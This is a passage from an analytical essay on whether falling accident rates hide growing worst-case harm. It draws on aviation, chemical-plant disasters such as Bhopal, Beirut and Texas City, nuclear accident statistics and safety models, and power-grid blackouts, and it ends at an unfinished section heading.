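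No accident since the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife has killed as many people, despite far more traffic. That collision killed 583 of the 644 people aboard the two planes. The same collision between two full Emirates A380s could kill more than 1,200, about twice the record.

The number of seats on an aircraft does not limit the harm to people on the ground, however. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew two Boeing 767s into the World Trade Center. The aircraft carried fewer than 160 people between them, but about 2,600 others died in and around the towers. This destructive potential was not new, since each 767 had roughly 10,000 gallons of fuel aboard, less than a long-range 707 could hold in the early 1960s.

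Earlier that year, Oster, Strong and Zorn had warned against playing down terrorism "simply because domestic aviation hasn't yet been a victim". Their examples were bombs in baggage, infiltrators among airport workers and missiles fired at aircraft. In each, the target is the airliner or the airport, so a list of possible disasters limited to these examples would have put the worst case at a few hundred deaths, or perhaps more at a crowded terminal. Passenger screening and locked cockpit doors have since made a repeat less likely, but a fully fueled airliner can still do as much damage.

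Aviation therefore supports the weak claim for only part of its history, because routine accidents did not always become rarer while the worst case grew. The claim fits best up to the 1970s, when reliable engines and air traffic control were reducing accidents and each new generation of jets carried far more people. The A380 extended the pattern slightly. Since 2007, accident rates have kept falling but the largest airliners have stopped growing, and the worst possible accident will become smaller as airlines retire their A380s. The harm from the worst attack, by contrast, depends mainly on fuel, speed and the number of people at the target.

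## Chemical plants: stored hazards and misleading injury rates

An airliner's fuel load and seat count limit the harm one crash can do. At a chemical plant, the worst possible harm depends mostly on how much dangerous material is in one place, how toxic or energetic it is, and how many people are close enough to be hurt.

### Quantity, toxicity and scale

Harm usually grows more slowly than the stock. When a cloud of flammable gas explodes, the distance at which flying glass and debris can still seriously injure people grows with the cube root of the quantity. The formula in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), a manual for plant operators from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, is

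distance in meters = 17 × (0.1 × TNT equivalent in kilograms)^(1/3)

The TNT equivalent is the mass of TNT with the same energy as the gas, and the 0.1 is the assumed fraction of that energy that goes into the blast. Fifty metric tons of propane gives a distance of about 620 meters, and 500 tons gives about 1,340, so ten times the propane endangers about 4.6 times the area. Ten 50-ton tanks placed far apart would endanger about twice as much land in total as one 500-ton tank, but a single explosion could reach at most a tenth of that land.

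How far a toxic gas release is dangerous depends on the gas's toxicity as well as its quantity. For gases about as dense as air, EPA's tables estimate this distance from the release rate divided by the concentration at which the gas becomes dangerous. Halving that concentration therefore increases the distance as much as doubling the release rate would.

Plants and tanks have grown because large ones are cheaper per ton. By an old engineering rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so doubling the capacity adds only about 52% to the cost. This is partly because a tank with ten times the volume needs only about 4.6 times the wall area. Cargoes have grown too. The first purpose-built commercial carriers of liquefied natural gas, in 1964, held about 27,000 cubic meters each, and the largest now hold about 266,000.

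A plant can, however, raise output without keeping a larger stock, because the stock equals daily use multiplied by the number of days the plant keeps the ingredient. A plant that uses 10 tons of an ingredient a day and keeps four days' supply holds 40 tons. If it made the ingredient on demand and used it within ten minutes, it would hold about 70 kilograms.

### How regulators estimate a worst-case release

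EPA's Risk Management Program requires American plants that hold more than a set amount of certain chemicals to report a worst-case release. The operator finds the largest quantity in any one vessel or pipe and assumes that all of it escapes. The scenario assumes that a toxic gas escapes within 10 minutes, that a toxic liquid spreads into a pool one centimeter deep or fills the surrounding dike and then evaporates, and that a flammable substance forms a cloud and detonates. For toxic releases, EPA also assumes stable air and a wind of only 1.5 meters per second, which disperse the gas slowly. The operator then calculates how far dangerous effects would reach and counts the people living within that distance.

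The method ignores what might cause the release and how likely it is, so it estimates something close to worst-case capacity. Many other studies assume a "credible" worst case, usually a complete break in the vessel's largest pipe, as Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* explains. The release rate then depends on the pressure and the size of the hole, and the vessel may take much longer than 10 minutes to empty.

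EPA expects its method to overestimate the effects in most cases, and it urges communities not to base emergency plans on the results. The number of people within the distance is also far higher than any likely death toll, because the gas drifts in one direction and many people in its path would survive. In January 2005 a train collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, a town of several thousand people, released about 60 tons of chlorine from a single rail car, and nine people died.

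The method can also underestimate the worst case. According to EPA, operators count only one vessel, even when a closed valve connects it to another. They also don't have to consider whether one failing vessel could damage its neighbors (EPA, *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*), although explosions often cause such damage. The program also leaves out some dangerous substances. In 2013 a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, and 15 people died. The depot had reported a worst case for its ammonia, but the program did not cover ammonium nitrate.

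### Bhopal, 1984

The deadliest industrial accident on record began in a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held about 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that the plant used to make an insecticide. The plant had stopped making MIC about six weeks earlier but still had to use up its stock.

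On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered the tank and reacted with the MIC. The reaction produced heat and gas, which raised the pressure, and most of the contents escaped through a vent and drifted over the city while people slept. People still dispute how the water got in. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed a badly isolated pipe that workers were washing out.

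The plant had several protections, and none of them stopped the release:

- Managers had shut down the refrigeration system, which would have slowed the reaction, months earlier.
- The scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby and far too small for this release.
- The flare tower, which burns off gas, was out of service because workers had removed a section of corroded pipe.
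- The water sprays could not reach the top of the vent.

If all of these had been working, the accident would have been less likely and probably smaller. But they were all additions to a plant that kept tens of tons of MIC next to crowded neighborhoods. Bhopal's population also grew from about 385,000 in 1971 to 670,000 in 1981, so the worst case would have become more severe even if the plant had never changed.

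Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than five. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and Indian authorities later compensated families for about 5,300. Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days, and more than 22,000 in total. Families and officials buried or cremated many victims quickly, often without a record, and nobody had an accurate count of the people in the shantytowns near the plant. The largest disagreement is over later deaths, because many survivors with gas-damaged lungs died years afterward of diseases that also kill people who were never exposed. Even the observed maximum is therefore uncertain, though it should be the easiest of the severe outcomes to measure.

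### Beirut, 2020

The Bhopal plant had operators and safety equipment, but the hazard in Beirut was a pile of bags in a warehouse. A cargo ship carrying 2,750 metric tons of ammonium nitrate, which is used in fertilizer and explosives, stopped in the port in 2013 and never left. Port workers moved the cargo to the warehouse the following year. Customs officials wrote to judges several times asking for permission to get rid of it.

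On August 4, 2020, a fire in the warehouse detonated the ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed more than 200 people, injured about 7,000 and left about 300,000 homeless. In the previous six years, the warehouse had produced nothing and, as far as the public record shows, had had no serious accident. The danger would have been clear from an inventory, but not from an accident rate per ton produced or per hour worked.

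The cargo could probably have done even more damage. The FBI estimated that only about 552 of the 2,750 tons exploded. If all of it had detonated, the cube-root rule implies that each level of blast damage would have reached about 70% farther and covered nearly three times the area. Thieves may have taken some of the missing material before the fire, which would have reduced the largest possible explosion.

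### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the liquid was normally about six and a half feet deep. By 1 p.m. it was 158 feet deep, but a badly calibrated gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. One high-level alarm had sounded that morning, and a second failed. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

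The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure until three relief valves opened. They discharged into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum overflowed too, and about 7,600 gallons, nearly enough to fill a tanker truck, shot out of the stack in just under two minutes. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

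The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion, and 43,000 people had to stay indoors.

There were many warning signs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) lists eight earlier releases from the same stack, at most three of which the company had investigated. In more than three quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP had also ordered its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed spending by 25%, and it sought another 25% cut for 2005.

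In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" rate of recordable injuries to a senior executive. But the number of leaks and other losses of containment rose 52% between 2002 and 2004, from 399 to 607 a year. A rise in reported leaks can mean better reporting, as with incidents on Norway's railways. That explanation seems unlikely at Texas City, where some workers feared retaliation for reporting problems and the refinery was falling behind on repairs and safety actions.

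BP's vice president for refinery health and safety told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". A business plan dated two days earlier had warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

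However, one routine measure, the number of deaths, did show that Texas City was unsafe. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 workers had died there, including three in 2004. BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so these deaths hardly affected it.

### Why slips and explosions have different causes

After the explosion, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to review its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. This gave the company a "false sense of confidence". The panel added that other companies also relied on injury rates in this way.

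A slip or fall usually involves one worker and a visible hazard nearby. Training, gloves, handrails and machine guards prevent many of these injuries. An explosion can start with corrosion inside a pipe, a faulty gauge or a relief system that is too small, none of which a worker can correct by being careful. Preventing explosions takes inspection, maintenance, engineering and checks on changes to the plant. A company can spend heavily on one kind of safety while neglecting the other.

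Workplace injuries and major accidents such as explosions have some causes in common. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel believed that most accidents of both kinds result from weaknesses in the systems meant to prevent them. A very high injury rate may therefore be a reason to worry about explosions, but a low one is little evidence that a plant is safe from them.

A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major explosion rises. A refinery with 2,000 full-time workers and one recordable injury per 200,000 hours worked has 20 injuries a year. Suppose a safety campaign halves these injuries, while poor maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion like the one that killed 15 people at Texas City, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 a year. In 49 years out of 50, the refinery would report that its injury rate had halved, even though its expected deaths from explosions had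 doubled from 0.15 to 0.3 a year.

Regulators and the rest of the industry relied on similar figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. In the year before the explosion, 36 American refineries and petrochemical plants had no recordable injuries, up from 27 in 2003, as Oil & Gas Journal's *US refiners, petchem producers improve safety performance in 2004* reports. The industry has since adopted separate indicators for process safety.

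Texas City is strong evidence that a falling injury rate can hide a growing danger, but weaker evidence that the worst possible accident became more harmful. The drum and stack were a 1950s design, and the probability of an accident seems to have changed most. The trailers did increase the possible death toll, because they brought more people within reach of the same explosion.

### Removing the hazard

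Companies can also make the worst possible accident less severe. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summarized the idea in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this *inherently safer design*. It includes storing less of a dangerous substance, using it at lower temperature or pressure, replacing it with a safer one, and simplifying the plant so that fewer things can go wrong.

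Washington's main sewage plant, Blue Plains, used to disinfect water with chlorine gas, which arrived in 90-ton rail cars. About 1.7 million people lived within reach of a worst-case release. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, the plant began replacing the gas with bleach, which can't form a comparable toxic cloud. In a 2006 survey for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, Paul Orum identified 284 American facilities that had made similar changes. He estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk of a major gas release from them. About half of the facilities that reported their costs had spent less than $100,000.

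Such a switch prevents small chlorine leaks as well as the largest one, so the accident rate and the worst-case harm can fall together. But it can also add routine risks. Replacing the chlorine in one 90-ton rail car takes about 180,000 gallons of strong bleach, or nearly 40 tanker trucks, and more trucks mean more road accidents. The bleach factory may also use chlorine, which would move some of the hazard there. Even so, removing the risk of a gas cloud over a capital city seems worth a few extra truck accidents.

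Storing less of a dangerous chemical can also reduce the hazard. A former Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, still kept up to about 200,000 pounds of MIC in 2008, more than twice the amount in the Bhopal tank. That year an explosion in another part of the plant killed two workers. The owner, Bayer, decided to cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80%, and in 2011 it gave up the chemical altogether.

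Moving people away from hazards also reduces the worst-case harm. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, industry guidelines now ban lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during major maintenance. The refinery exploded in 2018 while workers were preparing for such maintenance, injuring dozens of people but killing nobody. Luck also helped, because flying debris punctured an asphalt tank but missed a tank of highly toxic hydrogen fluoride that was closer to the blast.

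The evidence on whether major accidents have become rarer is mixed. According to EHS Today, at least 64 workers died at American refineries in the decade before the Texas City explosion and at least 58 in the decade after it. These counts include everyday accidents and do not adjust for hours worked. But plants in EPA's program reported fewer accidents with serious effects, down from about 150 a year from 2004 to 2013 to just under 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. The number of plants also fell, but by much less.

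Potential worst-case harm also appears to have fallen in the United States. Around 2000, company filings showed 123 plants with more than a million people within reach of a worst-case release. By 2012 there were 89, even though the population had grown. Changes in how companies made their calculations may explain part of the decline, and the filings count only one vessel per release. Still, the figures since 2000 fit the pattern poorly, because the accident rate and the worst case seem to have fallen together. The pattern fits better in the decades before Bhopal, when plants and the cities around them were growing, but nobody was collecting comparable worst-case estimates then.

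## Nuclear power: fewer accidents, more concentrated losses

A nuclear reactor, like a chemical plant, contains a stock of dangerous material that largely determines how much harm the worst accident could do. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments called fission products, which still give off heat after the reactor shuts down. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and about 0.5% after a day. Without cooling, it melts the core and fission products escape from the fuel. If they also get through the steel vessel and the containment building around it, they can make land uninhabitable for decades.

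### Three accidents, five melted cores

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material. Roughly 144,000 people left their homes for about a week. The review *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* notes no reports of direct health effects from the radiation.

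On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test on a reactor whose design made it unstable at low power. A power surge blew the reactor apart. It had no Western-style containment building, and it burned for about ten days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators. *Anticipation and Resilience 10 years after Fukushima* (2021), a report by the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, recounts how three cores melted, causing lasting contamination and severe social and economic harm. Nobody died from radiation at the time, but hundreds of people, many of them elderly, died as a result of the evacuation.

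*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that each disaster had a smaller precursor at another plant. A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977. A fuel channel failed in 1975 at a Leningrad reactor of the Chernobyl type. In 1999, a storm partly flooded the Blayais plant in France and left two of its reactors without outside power.

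### What changed around 1980

The main statistical evidence that nuclear losses became more concentrated is a 2015 study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, at power plants and at other sites such as fuel factories. They measured each event's severity in 2013 dollars as the total of property damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, and $6 million for each death. Most of their analysis covers events that cost at least $20 million, because records of smaller ones are less complete.

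The rate of these events fell from about one per 100 reactor-years just before Chernobyl to about one per 240 just after, according to the study's fitted curves. The further decline since 1986 is not statistically significant, so the rate may have stayed level at about one event a year worldwide.

The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima alone, at $166 billion, made up nearly 60% of all the recorded damage. In a later summary, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) wrote that past reforms had "apparently spawned" accidents with major costs. The study offers little evidence for this causal claim beyond the timing.

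The fall in the accident rate looks solid, since it appears in several different models. The change in accident sizes is much less certain and is based on 44 events before 1980 and 59 after. If both groups came from the same distribution, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). But the researchers chose 1980 after looking at the data, which makes a chance result more likely than that figure suggests. Their test also measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which usually lies near the middle. The drop in the median alone could produce the result, so the test isn't evidence of a heavier tail.

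Better reporting could explain part of the drop in the median, as the researchers acknowledge. If companies disclosed more $30 million events after Three Mile Island, the median would fall even if the accidents were the same. The true accident rate would then have fallen by more than the study measured.

The heavier tail depends mostly on the three events that cost more than $10 billion: Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 leak of sodium coolant at Tsuruga, Japan. No event that large happened before 1980, but the world's power reactors had run for only about 2,000 reactor-years by then, compared with nearly 14,000 from 1980 to 2014. Even if such events had been as frequent per reactor-year before 1980 as they were afterward, there would have been about a 65% chance of none in the early period. If the threshold for a large event is set lower, large events became rarer, since 11 of the 15 costliest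 in the database, all above $1.3 billion, happened before 1980.

### The stable tail of 2012

Three years earlier, Sornette and colleagues had found no such change. They used an older database of 99 events, divided nuclear history into five periods, and estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 in each. The number of events per year had fallen after Chernobyl, but the mix of sizes had not changed detectably. They concluded that safety work had prevented accidents without making the remaining ones less severe. If so, $10 billion accidents became rarer in the same proportion as $30 million ones.

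The two results conflict less than they seem to. With 25 events in each period, the standard error of an exponent of 0.7 is at least 0.14, so the 2012 study could easily have missed a change from 0.9 to 0.6. The 2015 study had about 75% more events and compared whole distributions, while the 2012 estimates covered only the tail. Adding many small events from after 1980 would change a comparison of whole distributions a great deal but would barely change the tail estimates. Sornette and colleagues cautioned that their data were not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

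### Revised costs

The cost estimates have since changed by more than any of these tests allowed for. The 2015 study put Chernobyl at $32 billion. An article on the website of the Russian political party Yabloko objected that official figures from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia implied at least $500 billion. By 2016 the researchers had raised their estimate to $259 billion, according to *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016).

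| Accident | 2015 study | 2016 revision | 2018 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion | $110–225 billion |
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |

With the 2016 figures, Fukushima's share of all damage falls from nearly 60% to about a third. In the final version of the study, published in 2017, Wheatley and colleagues report instead that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events.

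The 2018 database, with about 900 events, is a larger change. Its compilers, including two of the 2015 researchers, consider it much better than the earlier one. They call it "improper and misleading" to count accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors alongside those at commercial plants. The 2015 study included some of these accidents, such as a 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant, which it ranked as the fourth-costliest event.

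The 2018 costs also include the safety upgrades that an accident forced on other plants, which make up most of Three Mile Island's total. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, started by a worker checking for air leaks with a candle, cost $32 billion to $54 billion on the same basis. Both accidents happened before 1980, so by this measure the distribution of losses in the early period also had a heavy tail. Without the upgrades, which also made other reactors safer, Three Mile Island cost roughly $10 billion to $25 billion and Browns Ferry $2 billion to $4 billion.

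Losses remain highly concentrated after every revision. In the 2018 database, the three major accidents account for about 80% of the cost of all 870 civilian events. The evidence that the concentration increased around 1980 is much weaker, because it depends on which sites and costs one counts.

### The official severity scale

Researchers measure severity in dollars partly because the official International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) works badly for statistics. The scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the top score, but they would need a 10 or 11 to fit the relationship between score and cost among smaller events. Only about half of the events in the 2016 data had a score.

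The scale also understates near misses. Wheatley and colleagues point out that an event with more than a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster can score no higher than 3 if luck prevented the harm. Yet a 1999 accident that killed two workers at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, scored 4.

Cost is also a flawed measure of danger. A 2007 earthquake shut down the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan and cost $13 billion to $16 billion, mostly in lost electricity, but the event scored 0 because the reactors shut down safely.

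The 2015 study also used a scale based on the logarithm of the radiation released. It gives Three Mile Island 7.9 and Chernobyl 8.0, although Chernobyl did far more harm, because most of what escaped at Three Mile Island was inert gas that dispersed. This weakens the study's claim that the worst releases are "dragon kings", events too large to belong even to a heavy-tailed distribution. For radiation, that claim rests on four outliers among 15 releases, and Three Mile Island is one of the four.

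### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Too few meltdowns have occurred to estimate their frequency directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, a method called probabilistic safety analysis (PSA). Analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. For each one, an event tree traces what happens if each safety system works or fails, and a fault tree breaks each system's failure down into human errors and failures of pumps, valves and switches.

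Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. If the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, this sequence melts the core once in 1.25 million years.

Now suppose that one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail about one time in 700, and meltdowns become 3.5 times as frequent. Floods that destroyed the power lines and both generators at once would add far more risk, even if they came only once in 10,000 years, and an analysis that left them out would miss most of the total.

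Early estimates of the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency differed enormously, partly because of such shared causes. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

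Modern analyses are much more thorough. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages. An analysis can have three levels. The first estimates the frequency of core damage, the second estimates the frequency and size of radioactive releases, and the third estimates the harm to people and the environment. Most countries require only the first two. International guidelines allow existing plants at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and new plants one per 100,000.

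Actual meltdowns have been more frequent. Five commercial cores melted in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000, with a 95% interval of roughly one per 1,000 to one per 10,000. If the three at Fukushima count as a single accident, the rate is one per 5,000.

Part of the gap arises because the analyses are incomplete. About 30% of the significant precursors at American plants from 2000 to 2010 followed sequences missing from the regulator's models. Analysts have also usually studied one reactor at a time and often left out earthquakes and floods. But the historical record is an imperfect check too, because it pools today's reactors with those of the 1970s and with Chernobyl, which had an unusual design.

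Analysts can use near misses, known as precursors, to estimate meltdown rates separately for old and new reactors. They estimate the probability that each near miss would have become a meltdown, add up the probabilities, and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, ten near misses over 100 reactor-years, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown, would imply one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years.

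Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used this method in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) to estimate that the United States has had about one core-damage accident per 17,000 reactor-years since 1980. The regulator's estimate for 1969 to 1979 was about one per 430. This is some of the best evidence that severe accidents, as well as moderate ones, became less likely. However, the method isn't fully independent of PSA, because the probability for each near miss comes from the same kind of model. It may also miss rare external disasters. One of the researchers works at the Leibstadt nuclear plant.

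Small errors in such models can have large effects on the tail. In a simple model by Sornette and colleagues, an accident at any level of severity has probability β of escalating to the next level, and the damage added at each level is Λ times the damage added at the one before. The tail exponent is then

α = |ln β| / ln Λ

Fitting the model to engineers' calculations gives β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so α is about 2.2. Fitting it to recorded losses gives β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so α is about 0.5. Underestimating β and Λ by about 5% each is enough to make an extremely heavy tail look fairly light. The comparison is not quite fair to the engineers, because the recorded losses include lost production and accidents at other kinds of nuclear facilities.

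### Official worst cases from 1957 to 2012

American government studies of the worst reactor accident at first predicted growing harm. In 1957, WASH-740 estimated that an accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. An update in the mid-1960s gave even worse results, simply because reactors had become larger and contained more fission products. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not publish the update.

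Larger reactors also made containment a less certain safeguard. Wellock writes that in 1966 experts realized the molten core of a large reactor might have enough energy to get through the vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that they had counted on containment to keep radioactivity from escaping in every case. From then on, they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

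Later studies mostly predicted fewer early deaths, though they did not all measure the same thing.

| Study | Accident considered | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | Loss of coolant, with failed cooling and containment | 3,400 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Worst case | 3,300 |
| Siting study, 1982 | Very large release at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 92 |
| Siting study, 1982 | Very large release at Surry, Virginia | 45 |
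| SOARCA, 2012 | Selected scenarios at the same two plants | Essentially zero |

The last of these is the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the current American regulator. *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes the report's comparison with the 1982 results. The NRC used more detailed computer models, in which accidents develop more slowly, giving people more time to leave, and release less radioactive material.

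The table overstates the decline in the worst case. The 1982 figures for Peach Bottom and Surry are not the study's maximums. Its estimate for a reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, under the most unfavorable conditions, was up to 19,000 early deaths, according to figures republished by the campaign group NIRS. SOARCA was designed to be realistic and modeled a few important scenarios, not the most harmful ones conceivable.

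Predicted cancers also fell much less than predicted early deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, examined a 2010 draft of SOARCA in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*. For people within 50 miles, the draft's average predicted risk of dying of cancer was about one third of the risk under the 1982 study's worst-case release.

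Fukushima's radiation caused no early deaths, which supports the later studies on that point. But the accident's estimated cost of $166 billion is well above the property damage in the Reactor Safety Study's worst case. That damage was $14 billion, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a summary by the Canadian campaign group CCNR. This is about $66 billion in 2013 dollars, though the Fukushima estimate covers three reactors and more kinds of cost.

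### Larger reactors and shared sites

WASH-740 assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, and the largest reactors now produce about 4,500. The stock of short-lived fission products such as iodine-131 is proportional to power, so the largest reactors now hold about nine times as much as the one in WASH-740. Most of this growth happened by the 1980s.

Putting several reactors on one site raises the worst case further, because a single flood can disable all of them. At Fukushima Daiichi, explosions at some reactors also damaged equipment and delayed work at others. If failures were independent, and each of six reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, two or more would melt down in the same year only about once in 7 million years.

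The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 kilometers to the south. One of its outside power lines survived, and with good management and some luck the staff kept all four cores from melting. If that line had failed too, the same earthquake could have melted as many as seven cores.

Most of the remaining risk seems to come from causes outside the reactor. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) attribute 95% of it to external factors. They calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one per 300 years worldwide. The 2017 version of the earlier study estimated a 50% chance of one within 60 to 150 years. We can't yet tell which estimate is closer, because even at the highest of these rates there would be an 84% chance of going the 15 years since Fukushima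 without another such accident.

Nuclear power therefore fits the weak claim best from the 1950s to the 1980s, when reactors and sites grew larger while safety improved. Since then the accident rate has fallen further, but reactors have grown little and official estimates of the harm from an accident have mostly declined.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than fossil fuels, even counting its disasters. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, each of which could supply about 100,000 American homes for a year. The World Health Organization has projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed at Chernobyl, and Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation and its aftermath. Together, these come to about 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour.

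Widely used estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity are about 25 for coal and 3 for natural gas, mostly from air pollution, and 0.02 to 0.04 for solar and wind. Coal plants with modern filters cause fewer deaths than the coal average. Some estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll reach 60,000, which would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.6, still well below gas.

The cost of accidents is also modest on average. Wheatley and colleagues multiply one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years by an average cost of $100 billion, which gives $10 million per reactor-year. For a reactor that generates 10 terawatt-hours a year, that is 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than their figure for the harm from fossil fuels. At $400 billion per accident, near the top of the range for Fukushima, it would be 0.4 cents. The country where an accident happens would bear most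 of its cost, while the harm from coal is spread over many years and all the countries that burn it.

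## Power grids: how preventing small blackouts can enlarge big ones

The size of the worst possible blackout depends on how many lines and power plants a single failure can bring down, whereas the worst accident at a reactor depends mainly on the material inside it. Large blackouts often spread as a cascade, in which each part that fails overloads or disables others.

### How overloads spread

Electricity divides among the available lines according to their physical properties. When one line fails, the others pick up its power almost instantly. Suppose three identical lines bring 600 megawatts to a city, and each can carry up to 320. If one fails, the other two carry 300 each and the city keeps its full supply. If demand grows by 15%, each line carries 230 megawatts, still well below its limit. But a single failure would now put 345 on each remaining line. Both would disconnect to avoid damage,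 and the city would lose power. Until a line failed, residents would see no difference between the two situations.

A cascade of this kind split the European grid on January 8, 2021. Demand was low in the south because of warm weather and Orthodox holidays, and high in the colder center and west, so unusually large amounts of power flowed from south to north. According to slides from IAEE, an association of energy economists, a device linking two parts of a Croatian substation tripped, neighboring lines overloaded, and the grid separated in 20 seconds. The northwestern part was short of power but recovered because customers contracted to disconnect in an emergency cut their use by about 1,700 megawatts.

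On August 14, 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and failed. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room. The remaining lines overloaded, and within minutes the failure spread across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* (2013), and more than 50 million people lost power.

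The largest blackout by population happened in India. On July 30, 2012, the northern grid collapsed after a heavily loaded link to the western grid failed. The next day the northern, eastern and northeastern grids all went down, in a region of about 600 million people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *13 of the Largest Power Outages in History* identifies a shortage of power plants as a factor only in the Indian case.

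### What a larger grid gains and risks

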